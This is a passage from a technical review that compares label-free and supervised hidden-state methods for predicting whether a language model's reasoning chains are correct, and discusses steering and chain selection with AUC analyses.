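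HaloScope uses this score only to create provisional labels. It labels answers above a threshold as untrue and the rest as true, then trains a small neural network to separate the two groups. The network's output is the final score. Because the network takes the whole activation as input, including signs, it can detect differences that the squared projection misses. With Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HaloScope reached an AUC of 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a supervised version. It still needs some labels, because Du and colleagues chose the layer, the threshold and the number of directions on 100 validation questions.

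Projection energy could supply labels for the same second stage. At the threshold from the earlier calculation, which wrongly flags 20% of correct chains, about 44% of the flagged chains would be incorrect, compared with 25% of the unflagged ones. These labels would be very noisy, but a classifier might still learn something from them.

*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) takes its subspace from the model's weights. The unembedding matrix converts the last layer's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *HARP* ranks directions by how strongly they affect these scores and keeps roughly the 5% with the least effect. It calls this the reasoning subspace, on the theory that directions the output step barely uses must serve the model's internal reasoning. Removing the subspace barely changed the ranking of the most probable tokens, which confirms that the output step makes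 little use of it. The label "reasoning" is still a hypothesis, as is "logical" in the work of Fang and colleagues.

HARP is a supervised method that trains a network on labelled answers to convert each token's coordinates in the subspace into a hallucination score. The answer's score is the maximum over its tokens. The coordinates preserve the sign and direction that energy discards. In the room example, (3, 4, 12) and (−3, −4, 12) had the same energy, but a network can easily distinguish their subspace coordinates, (3, 4) and (−3, −4).

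Taking the maximum token score keeps a short error from being averaged away. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, an answer names Shanghai as the capital of the United States, and the token "Shanghai" scores 0.73. If nine other tokens scored 0.01 each, the mean would be only 0.08. But the maximum is more likely to produce a false alarm in a long chain. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a falsely high score, about 18% of 200-token chains would contain at least one. Hu and colleagues tested question answering, not long reasoning chains.

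With LLaMA-3.1-8B, HARP reached AUCs between 0.866 and 0.929 on four question-answering datasets, while HaloScope's ranged from 0.533 to 0.762. On three of the four, HaloScope's AUC was within 0.01 of that of perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own text. HaloScope's lowest AUC, 0.533, was on TyDiQA, a reading comprehension test on which Du and colleagues had reported 0.940 with Llama 2 7B, so a method that works well with one model can apparently fail with another.

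Hu and colleagues also ran a control that Fang and colleagues did not run for prediction. They picked directions at random from the same matrix, and the AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.595 on one dataset and from 0.885 to 0.758 on another, so the choice of subspace mattered. However, their test set includes all the questions for which none of the model's sampled answers was right. A detector could do well on these by recognising topics the model has learned nothing about.

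### Movement between tokens and layers

Other label-free scores don't use a subspace at all. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure how far the activations move as the model writes. Their score, StALT, is

$$\mathrm{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_t^{(\ell)}\,\big\|h_t^{(\ell)} - h_{t-1}^{(\ell)}\big\|,
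\qquad
w_t^{(\ell)} = \frac{\exp\big\|h_t^{(\ell)} - h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big\|}{\sum_{m=1}^{L}\exp\big\|h_t^{(m)} - h_t^{(m-1)}\big\|}.$$

The distance in the first formula is between neighbouring tokens at the same layer. The weights add up to 1 for each token and are larger for layers that change its activation more.

The exponential makes these weights very uneven. If three layers change an activation by 2, 3 and 10 units, the third gets 99.9% of the weight. For the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, giving all the weight to the layer with the largest weight left the AUC unchanged to four decimal places. In practice, StALT is the average distance between neighbouring tokens at whichever layer changes the activation most.

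StALT worked best on models trained to reason at length, reaching 0.78 on MATH-500 with Qwen3-1.7B. These models tend to write shorter chains when they are right, so StALT might only have been measuring length. To check, Furuya and Tanimura grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 chains by length and computed the AUC within each group. StALT still predicted correctness, so length can't fully explain its performance. But the groups were coarse, and across all the chains, counting tokens did slightly better than StALT (0.71 against 0.69).

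Furuya and Tanimura also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no such reasoning training. StALT's AUC was only 0.56 on MATH-500 and 0.54 on GSM8K. They compared it with Chain-of-Embedding, an earlier label-free score that combines how far a response's activations move from layer to layer with the angle of that movement. Its CoE-R variant reached 0.68 and 0.56 on the same two datasets, and its CoE-C variant reached 0.64 and 0.59. On three further sets of science and general-knowledge questions, none of the three methods had an AUC above 0.57. Label-free geometric scores are thus generally weak on this model, and an AUC of 0.64 for projection energy isn't unusually low.

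The same comparison shows that the relationship between a score and correctness can reverse from one model to another. On MATH-500, CoE-R had an AUC of 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but 0.29 for Qwen3-8B, which is worse than chance and means that incorrect chains tended to score higher than correct ones. The relationship between projection energy and correctness could also reverse on another model.

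In *How Hard Does It Think?*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a "reasoning energy", which measures how much the pattern of similarities among a step's tokens changes from layer to layer. Despite the similar name, it does not involve projection onto a subspace. They found that incorrect chains tend to have less reasoning energy in certain kinds of step, especially final verification or synthesis. Combined with the token count, it predicted failures at least as well as token probabilities on most of their benchmarks.

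### What labels add

A supervised probe can learn which directions matter, which sign indicates correctness, and how to cancel irrelevant variation. For example, suppose each chain has two coordinates. The first is the sum of a correctness signal, +1 or −1, and a topic contribution, +10 or −10. The second contains only the topic contribution.

| Chain | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_1^2 + c_2^2$ | $c_1 - c_2$ |
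|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, topic A | 11 | 10 | 221 | 1 |
| Correct, topic B | −9 | −10 | 181 | 1 |
| Incorrect, topic A | 9 | 10 | 181 | −1 |
| Incorrect, topic B | −11 | −10 | 221 | −1 |

The squared length, which is the numerator of projection energy, has an AUC of 0.5. The first coordinate alone reaches 0.75, because the correct chain scores higher in three of the four pairs. The difference $c_1 - c_2$ separates the chains perfectly. A probe can learn to subtract the second coordinate, even though that coordinate contains no information about correctness by itself.

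A simpler supervised method subtracts the average activation for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones. In this example, the difference points along the first coordinate, so its AUC is 0.75. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used this method with only fifty labelled questions and distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answers' token probabilities. A logistic regression probe trained on the same questions had nearly the same accuracy, perhaps because fifty examples are too few to learn much cancellation. The method scores short candidate answers, not reasoning chains. The paper also appears as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its claims may have become more cautious.

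Armstrong and colleagues also computed a direction without using incorrect answers, by subtracting the activation for a question with no answer from the activation for the same question with its correct answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, this difference was about five times as consistent across questions, relative to its noise, as the difference between correct and incorrect answers. But when they used it to choose among the options in multiple-choice questions, they got only 26% right, compared with 45% for the correct-minus-incorrect direction. They conclude that it represents the presence of any answer, correct or not.

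The logical subspace may have a similar problem, because Fang and colleagues fit it only on valid reference proofs. One could instead look for directions that separate valid proofs from deliberately broken ones, which a program could easily generate.

To measure directly what the squaring discards, one could average each chain's 32 coordinates and train a linear probe on them. If the probe's AUC on new questions were much higher than 0.64, the subspace would contain information about correctness that the energy doesn't capture. If the AUC were about the same, a different formula probably wouldn't help much.

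### Supervised probes on reasoning chains

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang and colleagues) examines models that often reach several intermediate answers before settling on one. The experiment splits each chain wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check" signals a new attempt. A second language model extracts the answer from each part and labels it correct or incorrect. The probe, a small neural network, predicts this label from the last layer's activation at the end of the part. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

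When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, the AUC was generally above 0.7. It exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The probes did worse on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, with an AUC of 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built from Llama-3.1-8B. KnowLogic is closer to PrOntoQA than the mathematics datasets are, so its AUC is a useful comparison for the projection score, although the questions and models differ.

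The probes were also fairly well calibrated. Their average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.01 to 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.08 to 0.14 on AIME.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether its answers to GSM8K problems would be correct. They prompted the model to begin each reasoning step with "Step" and a number, and recorded the activations just before each of these markers and just before the final answer.

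How well the activations predicted correctness depended heavily on where in the chain Sun and colleagues took them. The change from the first step to the second gave an average AUC of 0.63 across layers. The activation before the final answer, combined with the change over the last step, gave 0.83 on average and 0.87 at the best layer. Across three random seeds, the best-layer AUC averaged 0.852, compared with 0.649 for the number of steps alone. The best-layer AUC was still 0.847 after they balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect chains.

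The late signal may partly come from the last step already stating the answer, a problem that also appeared in Kirin's tests. It still suggests that averaging projection energy over the whole chain is a poor choice. If correct and incorrect chains differ mainly near the end, the earlier tokens dilute the difference. Fang and colleagues could check this by computing the energy over only the last step.

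Sun and colleagues also found that last-layer hidden states move less between the last step and the final answer in incorrect chains (102 units on average) than in correct ones (115). Furuya and Tanimura found the opposite pattern on the same model and dataset, but with a very different measurement. Greater movement between neighbouring tokens, averaged over all tokens and layers, was associated with incorrect answers (an AUC of 0.39). The claim that more movement means better reasoning is therefore too vague to be a prediction unless it specifies how movement is measured.

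### Transfer and the cost of labels

A probe trained on one kind of question may not work on another. The following AUCs are for R1-Distill-Llama-8B in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues:

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A probe trained on GSM8K or MATH works almost as well on the other, but one trained on GSM8K barely beats chance on logic. A probe trained on logic does surprisingly well on AIME, with an AUC of 0.81, but its probabilities there are off by 0.31 on average.

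The GSM8K predictor from Sun and colleagues had a larger drop, from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500 and to 0.64 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It fell further, to 0.60, on GSM8K questions when the model could format its reasoning freely. The topic and difficulty were the same, so a probe can depend heavily on how the model lays out its text.

One possible reason for poor transfer is that a model represents correctness differently for different tasks. Armstrong and colleagues found that their directions for science questions, biology questions and questions about misconceptions were nearly perpendicular to one another in two small models. But they estimated the directions from fifty examples, and noise in those estimates would also make the directions look more different than they are. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas,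 2026) reports more overlap between tasks, using a different kind of label. The researchers inserted single activations from a chain into a prompt that asked for an immediate answer, and labelled each activation by whether the model then answered correctly. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, probes predicted this label with an average AUC of 0.84 on the task they were trained on, 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 on different types.

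A label-free score avoids overfitting to one dataset's labels, but the logical subspace might also fail to transfer to other datasets. Fang and colleagues tested prediction only on questions from the same generator that produced the proofs used to fit the subspace.

Avoiding labels would also have saved them little work. A worked solution includes the final answer, so anyone who can fit the subspace can also run the model on the same questions and label its chains automatically. At 70.6% accuracy, the 1,000 training questions would give about 700 correct and 300 incorrect chains, which is enough to train a simple probe. The extra work is generating those chains. For someone with proofs in both notations, the practical question is whether adding projection energy would improve such a probe.

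### Comparing the results

The methods can't be ranked by the AUCs in this table, because the tasks, prompts and proportions of incorrect answers differ. All the AUCs were measured on Llama-3.1-8B or a model derived from it.

| Method | Correctness labels needed | What the score uses | Task | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection energy | Only to choose the layer | Average share of activation in the logical subspace | PrOntoQA | 0.64 |
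| HaloScope, tested by Hu and colleagues | A small validation set | Activation at the last token | Four question-answering sets | 0.53–0.76 |
| StALT | None | Movement between neighbouring tokens | MATH-500; GSM8K | 0.56; 0.54 |
| Chain-of-Embedding (CoE-R) | None | Movement between layers | MATH-500; GSM8K | 0.68; 0.56 |
| HARP | Labelled answers | Highest token score, from coordinates in a subspace | Four question-answering sets | 0.87–0.93 |
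| Probe of Zhang and colleagues | Labelled intermediate answers | Last-layer activation at each answer | MATH; KnowLogic | 0.84; 0.67 |
| Probe of Sun and colleagues | Labelled chains | Activations around the last step | GSM8K | 0.87 |

A fair ranking requires testing the methods on the same chains. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* does this for Qwen2.5-7B, with three chains for each of 86 mathematics problems. A supervised classifier that used the position, spread and speed of the activations reached an AUC of 0.91. LLM-Check, a hallucination detector, reached 0.84 with its best score, and Chain-of-Embedding reached 0.76.

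However, half of those problems came from the easiest level of the benchmark and half from the hardest. The model solved 96% of the easy ones and 48% of the hard ones, so predicting correctness from difficulty level alone would give an AUC of about 0.80, higher than Chain-of-Embedding's. The comparison suggests that labels help, but much of the classifier's 0.91 could come from recognising hard problems.

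### Predicting the question or the attempt

A result from September 2026 makes many high AUCs in this field harder to interpret. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the ordinary AUC into two parts:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both chains answer the same question. It is zero when each question has only one chain, as in the experiments of Fang and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues.

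Sampling more chains barely changes this unless researchers report the within-question AUC separately. Suppose there are 100 questions with five correct and five incorrect chains each. Only 2,500 of the 250,000 pairs of correct and incorrect chains come from the same question, so $\lambda$, the share of such pairs, is 1%. A score with a between-question AUC of 0.85 and a within-question AUC of 0.5 would still have an overall AUC of almost 0.85.

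Bulut found this pattern in a reconstruction of a published probe. Activations from the first four tokens of reasoning predicted success with an AUC of 0.849, but the within-question AUC was 0.496, and it was also indistinguishable from chance at nine other early positions. On 192,000 chains from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut reached 0.873 by predicting each chain's success using only the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem.

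A preregistered test on two smaller models was less conclusive. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens to a baseline that used only the question raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.85, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167. The test therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit. Bulut also limits the conclusion to early signals, whereas mean projection energy is calculated over the whole chain.

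Complete answers seem to contain more information about the individual attempt. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a test of a supervised probe on ten sampled answers per question. Among questions with both correct and incorrect samples, the probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones at a rate well above chance, but its within-question AUC was lower than its overall AUC on every dataset.

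## Can the signal be used to change or choose the answer?

A score that predicts correctness might also be used to get more correct answers. One way is to alter the activations while the model writes so that the score goes up. This helps only if whatever the score measures causes correct answers, not just correlates with them. Another way is to sample several chains for a question and keep the one with the highest score, which helps only if the score tends to be higher for correct chains than for incorrect ones on the same question.

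Fang and colleagues used the logical subspace mainly to alter the activations, and the correctness score was part of their later analysis.

### The steering rule

At one layer, they replace each activation $h$ in the chain with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda\,\|h\|\,\frac{Ph}{\|Ph\|},$$

where $P$ projects onto the logical subspace. The fraction is a vector of length 1 that points along the activation's own projection, so the added vector has length $\lambda\|h\|$. On PrOntoQA with Llama-3.1-8B they steered at layer 16 with $\lambda = 0.08$, which makes the added vector 8% as long as the activation. The remaining layers then work with the altered activation. The activations for the question itself stay as they were.

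In the room example, the arrow (3, 4, 12) is 13 metres long, so steering lengthens its shadow by 1.04 metres, from 5 to 6.04, and the arrow becomes (3.62, 4.83, 12). The shadow still points the same way, so the rule doesn't push activations towards any "correct" position. If an activation wrongly represents Mip as cold, steering amplifies that error too. Any improvement must come from how the amplified content affects later layers and tokens.

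### Gains in accuracy

Fang and colleagues tested five models on four benchmarks, using separate development questions to choose the layer and $\lambda$ for each combination. Steering beat greedy decoding in all 20 combinations, by 1.6 to 11.0 percentage points and by 4.3 on average. The largest gain was on PrOntoQA with Phi-3-Mini, from 59.6% to 70.6%.

They also compared steering with putting three worked examples in the prompt and with taking the majority answer of three sampled chains, both common ways to improve reasoning. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. The two versions of ProofWriter differ in whether unstated facts count as false (closed world) or unknown (open world).

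| Method | FOLIO | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter, closed world | ProofWriter, open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 51.7 | 70.6 | 51.4 | 50.7 |
| Three worked examples | 60.6 | 72.4 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| Majority of three chains | 58.1 | 79.0 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
| Steering | 61.1 | 75.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 |

Worked examples outperformed steering in 11 of the 20 combinations, and voting outperformed it in six. But steering needs only one reasoning chain, doesn't lengthen the prompt, and can be combined with the other methods. On PrOntoQA, adding steering to voting raised accuracy from 79.0% to 81.0%.

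On 500 questions, a gain of 4.8 points is a net 24 extra correct answers, and a gain of 1.6 points is a net eight. Chance could easily produce the smallest gains, but it is much less likely to produce gains in all 20 comparisons, even though the comparisons are not independent because the models share test questions.

The subspace also helped on questions unlike those used to fit it. LogiQA 2.0 contains reading and inference problems based on Chinese civil service examinations. With the subspace fitted only on PrOntoQA proofs and $\lambda$ alone tuned on LogiQA, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 51.8% to 56.2% on the inference questions and from 48.8% to 51.8% on the multiple-choice questions. Phi-3-Mini gained 3.6 and 2.6 points, respectively.

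As a control, Fang and colleagues steered along random directions on PrOntoQA. This produced no systematic gain and often lowered accuracy, so an arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain the improvement. They don't state how many random directions they drew, which matters because the effects of random directions can vary widely. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a hand-built steering vector flipped a model's answer 48% of the time, but 20 random vectors of the same length flipped it between 16% and 58% of the time.

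### What steering does to the score

Steering raises the projection energy by construction. Scale an activation with energy $E$ to length 1. Its projection then has length $\sqrt{E}$, and the part outside the subspace has squared length $1 - E$. Steering adds $\lambda$ to the length of the projection and leaves the rest alone, so the new energy is

$$\tilde{E} = \frac{(\sqrt{E} + \lambda)^2}{(\sqrt{E} + \lambda)^2 + 1 - E}.$$

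For $E = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.08$, the projection grows from 0.224 to 0.304. Its square is 0.092, and the new energy is 0.092 / (0.092 + 0.95), or about 0.088. The energy of an activation at the random level would rise from 0.008 to 0.028.

Steering raises the energy whether or not the reasoning is sound, so a threshold set on unsteered chains no longer applies. At the steered layer, a threshold of 0.05 would accept any activation whose energy was above 0.022 before steering.

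Adjusting the threshold may not be enough, because steering can also change how chains rank. Suppose one chain has an energy of 0.05 at every token, and another has 0.01 at half of its tokens and 0.095 at the other half. The uneven chain has the higher mean before steering (0.0525 against 0.05) but the lower mean afterwards (0.087 against 0.088), even if the text of both chains stays the same. Fang and colleagues report the AUC only for unsteered chains, so anyone who wants to steer a model and also score its chains would have to measure it again on steered ones.

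### Does higher energy cause correct answers?

The gains are good evidence that amplifying the subspace's content helps on these benchmarks. They don't establish that higher energy causes chains to be correct, and the side effects of steering suggest another explanation.

On PrOntoQA, steering shortened chains that were wrong without it by an average of 9.83 steps (lines of text) and lengthened chains that were right without it by an average of 2.11. Fang and colleagues suggest that steering removes unproductive loops like the one about Polly.

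The whole gain could come from stopping loops, because an unfinished chain counts as wrong, while a random guess is right half the time. If 48 of the 147 wrong chains were unfinished, and steering only made the model stop and guess on those, it would gain 24 correct answers, which matches the observed improvement. About 42 unfinished chains could also produce the AUC of 0.64, so loops could explain both the prediction and the steering result without any link between energy and sound logic. They could also explain the LogiQA gains, because there too an output without a valid answer line counted as wrong.

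Some of the shortening may not be specific to the subspace. The wrong chains include those that happened to get stuck, so they are probably longer than usual. Almost any disturbance that sends the model down a different path would tend to shorten them through regression to the mean. Measuring chain length under random steering would show how much of the 9.83 steps is due to this effect.

Negative values of $\lambda$ caused sharp drops in accuracy, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that the direction is "task-positive". At $\lambda = -0.08$, an energy of 0.05 falls to 0.021, and an activation with an energy of 0.0064 loses its projection entirely. The model evidently relies on something in the subspace, so the subspace has a causal role. But much of its content seems to be names and nouns, and a model that loses the names in a problem will fail even if its logic is sound. The drop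 in accuracy from removing this information doesn't imply that having more of it makes a chain more likely to be correct.

A more direct test would compare accuracy only on questions where the model finishes its chain both with and without steering. If steering still raised accuracy on those questions, the loop explanation would be much less plausible.

### A strong predictor that brought little gain

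*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better predictor, but it was of little use for improving answers. The predictor is a linear probe trained on 100 competition mathematics problems to predict errors from the activation at the last token of a chain. On 200 other problems, the probe reached an AUC of 0.953 for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five samples. However, another table gives 0.80 for the same model and position, on 89 chains, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC on held-out problems was 0.811.

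They then tried to use the probe in four ways. In the steering experiment, they subtracted from each activation $\alpha$ times its component along the probe's error direction. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component, and larger values reverse it. The 3B model improved from 53% to at most 56%, and fell to 47% at $\alpha = 8$. The 7B model improved from 60% to 64%, also at $\alpha = 8$.

These gains are about as large as the average gain from the logical subspace, but the two sets of gains differ in consistency. Yuan and colleagues found no strength that clearly worked for both models, and their best figures are the highest of five attempts. Fang and colleagues fixed their settings beforehand and found gains in every combination.

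In the self-correction experiment, asking the model to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. Using the probe to choose between the original and the revision restored the original accuracy. Asking for a revision only when the answer was wrong, as a perfect probe would allow, gained only 1 point, so the limit here was the model's ability to revise, and no probe could have done much better.

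Knowing that a chain is wrong may not be enough to correct the answer. Subhnil and colleagues continued wrong chains many times from different points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. For more than half of them, it almost never could, even from the beginning. Retrying is most promising when the model could have recovered at every point tested, but at 8 billion parameters their probe rated 47% of those chains as probably correct.

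Yuan and colleagues' fourth experiment, besides best-of-$N$ selection, was *activation patching*, which copies activations from a correct chain into a wrong one for the same problem. Accuracy on the 3B model fell from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two sets of activations reduced it to zero. They regard this as the strongest evidence that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". But two chains generally have different words at the same position, so the copied activations don't fit the surrounding text. That mismatch alone could lower accuracy, even if the error signal had a causal role.

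In the same experiment, however, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. All the 7B accuracies in that table match fractions of 15 problems, so this is probably an improvement from five to seven correct answers. With so few problems, the experiment can neither establish an effect nor rule one out. Kirin's attempts to improve generation with a hidden-state signal also failed.

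### Why a readable signal may be a poor lever

Later layers may not use the information that a probe finds. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured this for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust. It splits the effect of pushing an activation in some direction into three factors: how much the output responds to that direction, whether the context leaves room for the concept, and whether the change favours the concept over unrelated words. If any factor is low, the push does little to promote the concept. A direction that promotes a concept in one context can also suppress it in another.

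In Llama-3.1-8B, the output's sensitivity to the hidden activations was concentrated in the equivalent of about 47 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the influential directions varied with the context. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to the most influential directions, steering improved by 17% for Llama and 118% for Gemma, while accuracy at detecting the concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Part of a probe's accuracy can therefore come from directions that are useless for steering. Canonical correlation can also select such directions, because it chooses them by how well two texts agree, regardless of how the directions affect the output.

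Other steering experiments also show that the direction that best detects an outcome can be poor at changing it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines conflicts between system and user instructions. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system's instruction only from 0.132 to 0.156, while a direction with weaker separation raised it to 0.530. *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) tested vectors that point from invalid to valid arguments, and every variant made two models worse at identifying fallacies. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), steering between apparently distinct modes of reasoning had about the same effect as steering with random vectors of the same size.

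Steering may work poorly in the phases of a chain where correctness is easiest to predict. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) learned a separate direction for each phase by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question. Right and wrong attempts were easiest to tell apart in the late phases, but steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the last two phases left its accuracy on GSM8K unchanged at 79.3%. Steering in the first phase raised accuracy to 83.3%, and steering throughout raised it to 84.6%. Early steering can affect everything the model writes afterwards, whereas the answer is mostly settled near the end.

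This result is weak evidence that correctness signals can sometimes help. The reported percentages fit a test of 150 questions in which 12 answers changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

### Choosing among several chains

Selection doesn't require the signal to be causal. Yuan and colleagues sampled 12 chains per problem and kept the one with the lowest predicted error:

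| How the answer was chosen | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56% | 72% |
| By the probe | 62% | 70% |
| By majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect choice | 88% | 91% |

For most problems at least one of the 12 chains was correct, but using the probe to select a chain yielded a correct one only slightly more often than random selection on the smaller model, and no more often than random on the larger one. The paper doesn't state how many problems this test used. If it used 100, each accuracy would have a standard error of four or five points, so the 13-point gap between the probe and voting on the 3B model is probably real.

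Even a good predictor of correctness can be bad at choosing among answers to the same question if it mostly tells easy questions from hard ones. In an extreme example from *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and a score gives every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. The score is perfectly calibrated, and if half of the questions are easy, its AUC is also 0.95. But all answers to the same question get the same score, so choosing by score is no better than choosing at random, which is right half of the time. With 12 samples per question, picking a correct answer whenever there is one would be right about 73% of the time.

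The probe of Yuan and colleagues can partly distinguish right from wrong chains for the same problem. They sampled five chains for each of 50 problems, and the 3B model produced both right and wrong chains on 18 of them. On those 18, the average predicted error was 0.278 for right chains and 0.481 for wrong ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, this would correspond to an AUC of about 0.65, far below 0.953.

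*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports similar figures from a much larger sample. On trivia questions, a probe for Qwen3-14B had an overall AUC of 0.948 but a within-question AUC of 0.743. Across four datasets and 1,019 mixed questions, the within-question AUC was 0.650. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was nearly as accurate as majority voting.

Early in a chain, the signal may barely separate correct from incorrect chains for the same question. He et al. trained ordinary probes on activations about 15% of the way through each chain. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of logical deduction puzzles, the AUC was 0.72 across questions but 0.53 among chains for the same question.

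When He and colleagues instead trained on pairs of right and wrong chains for the same question, and scored the final phase, the within-question AUC on those puzzles rose to 0.74. Using this score to choose the best of 32 chains gave 92.0% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for a probe trained in the ordinary way on an early part of the chain. They don't include majority voting in that comparison, so it is unclear whether the new score would beat it. *Tracing the Traces* (2025) uses selection to save compute. After 2,000 tokens, a supervised classifier picks the most promising of five partial chains, and only that one continues. This was about as accurate as a five-way vote and used less than half the compute.

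Nobody has reported using mean projection energy to select chains, and its within-question AUC is unknown. The following estimates of how much it could help assume that each sampled chain has an independent 70.6% chance of being correct and that scores are normally distributed. If the within-question AUC were 0.64, the same as the AUC across questions, keeping the highest-scoring of three chains would raise accuracy to about 79%, the same as the three-way vote. With an AUC of 0.56, accuracy would rise to about 74%, and with an AUC of 0.5 it would stay at 70.6%.

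## How does it compare with confidence, agreement and length?

Nobody, including Fang and colleagues, has published results comparing mean projection energy with the model's confidence, agreement among samples or chain length on the same chains. For now, a comparison has to rely on tests of the other three measures on different models and questions, plus some arithmetic for PrOntoQA.

### What each check measures and costs

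The *sequence log-probability* adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Researchers usually divide by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

*Token entropy* uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written at a position:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is 0.69 nats when two tokens have a probability of 50% each, and 0.06 nats when one has 99% and the other 1%. Its average over the chain is a measure of the model's uncertainty.

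*Stated confidence* is the number or phrase the model gives when asked how sure it is. A variant called P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is true. *Self-consistency*, or agreement, is the share of several sampled chains that give the most common answer. If six of eight chains end in "true", agreement is 0.75. *Chain length* is the number of tokens in the chain, and shorter chains are usually more likely to be correct.

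| Score | Extra text to generate | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | None | Probabilities of the tokens written |
| Token entropy | None | Probabilities of the alternatives too |
| Stated confidence | One short reply | Text only |
| Agreement among $k$ chains | $k - 1$ more chains | Text only |
| Chain length | None | Text only |
| Mean projection energy | None | Hidden activations and a fitted subspace |

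Agreement takes by far the most compute because it requires several chains for each problem. In Althoubi's experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote about 7,000 tokens per chain in its reasoning mode, so eight chains took about 57,000.

### Length

Althoubi compared most of these checks on the same 74,944 samples, which came from eight open-weight models answering 1,171 problems eight times each. The problems came from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain open-ended mathematics problems, while GPQA-Diamond (four options per question) and MMLU-Pro (ten) are multiple-choice tests. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each count as two of the eight models because Althoubi ran them with their reasoning mode on and off.

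Length alone predicted correctness with AUCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on the mathematics benchmarks, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Training a model to reason at length made no clear difference. On MATH-500, the average AUC was 0.872 for models with this training and 0.878 for those without it, and the highest (0.929) was for Gemma-3-27B, which was among those without it.

A likely reason is that hard mathematics problems take more writing and also produce more errors. Althoubi attributes the lower AUCs on multiple choice to answers that vary less in length. Braun and colleagues also found that the median incorrect chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct chain across their four benchmarks, but the lengths of correct and incorrect chains overlapped heavily.

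Of the four signals compared, length also lost the most AUC on new benchmarks in six of the eight models, and its loss was within 0.003 of the largest in the other two. Its AUC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH-500. Length is less informative on some tasks. Overfitting can't explain the drop, because using length requires no fitting. A fixed length cutoff would transfer even worse, since Qwen3-8B with reasoning averaged 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,058 on AIME.

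It is hard to guess how well length would do on PrOntoQA. Every question has five hops, so differences in difficulty should affect length less than they do in mathematics. But if many of the wrong chains are loops that hit the token limit, length could easily beat an AUC of 0.64.

### Agreement

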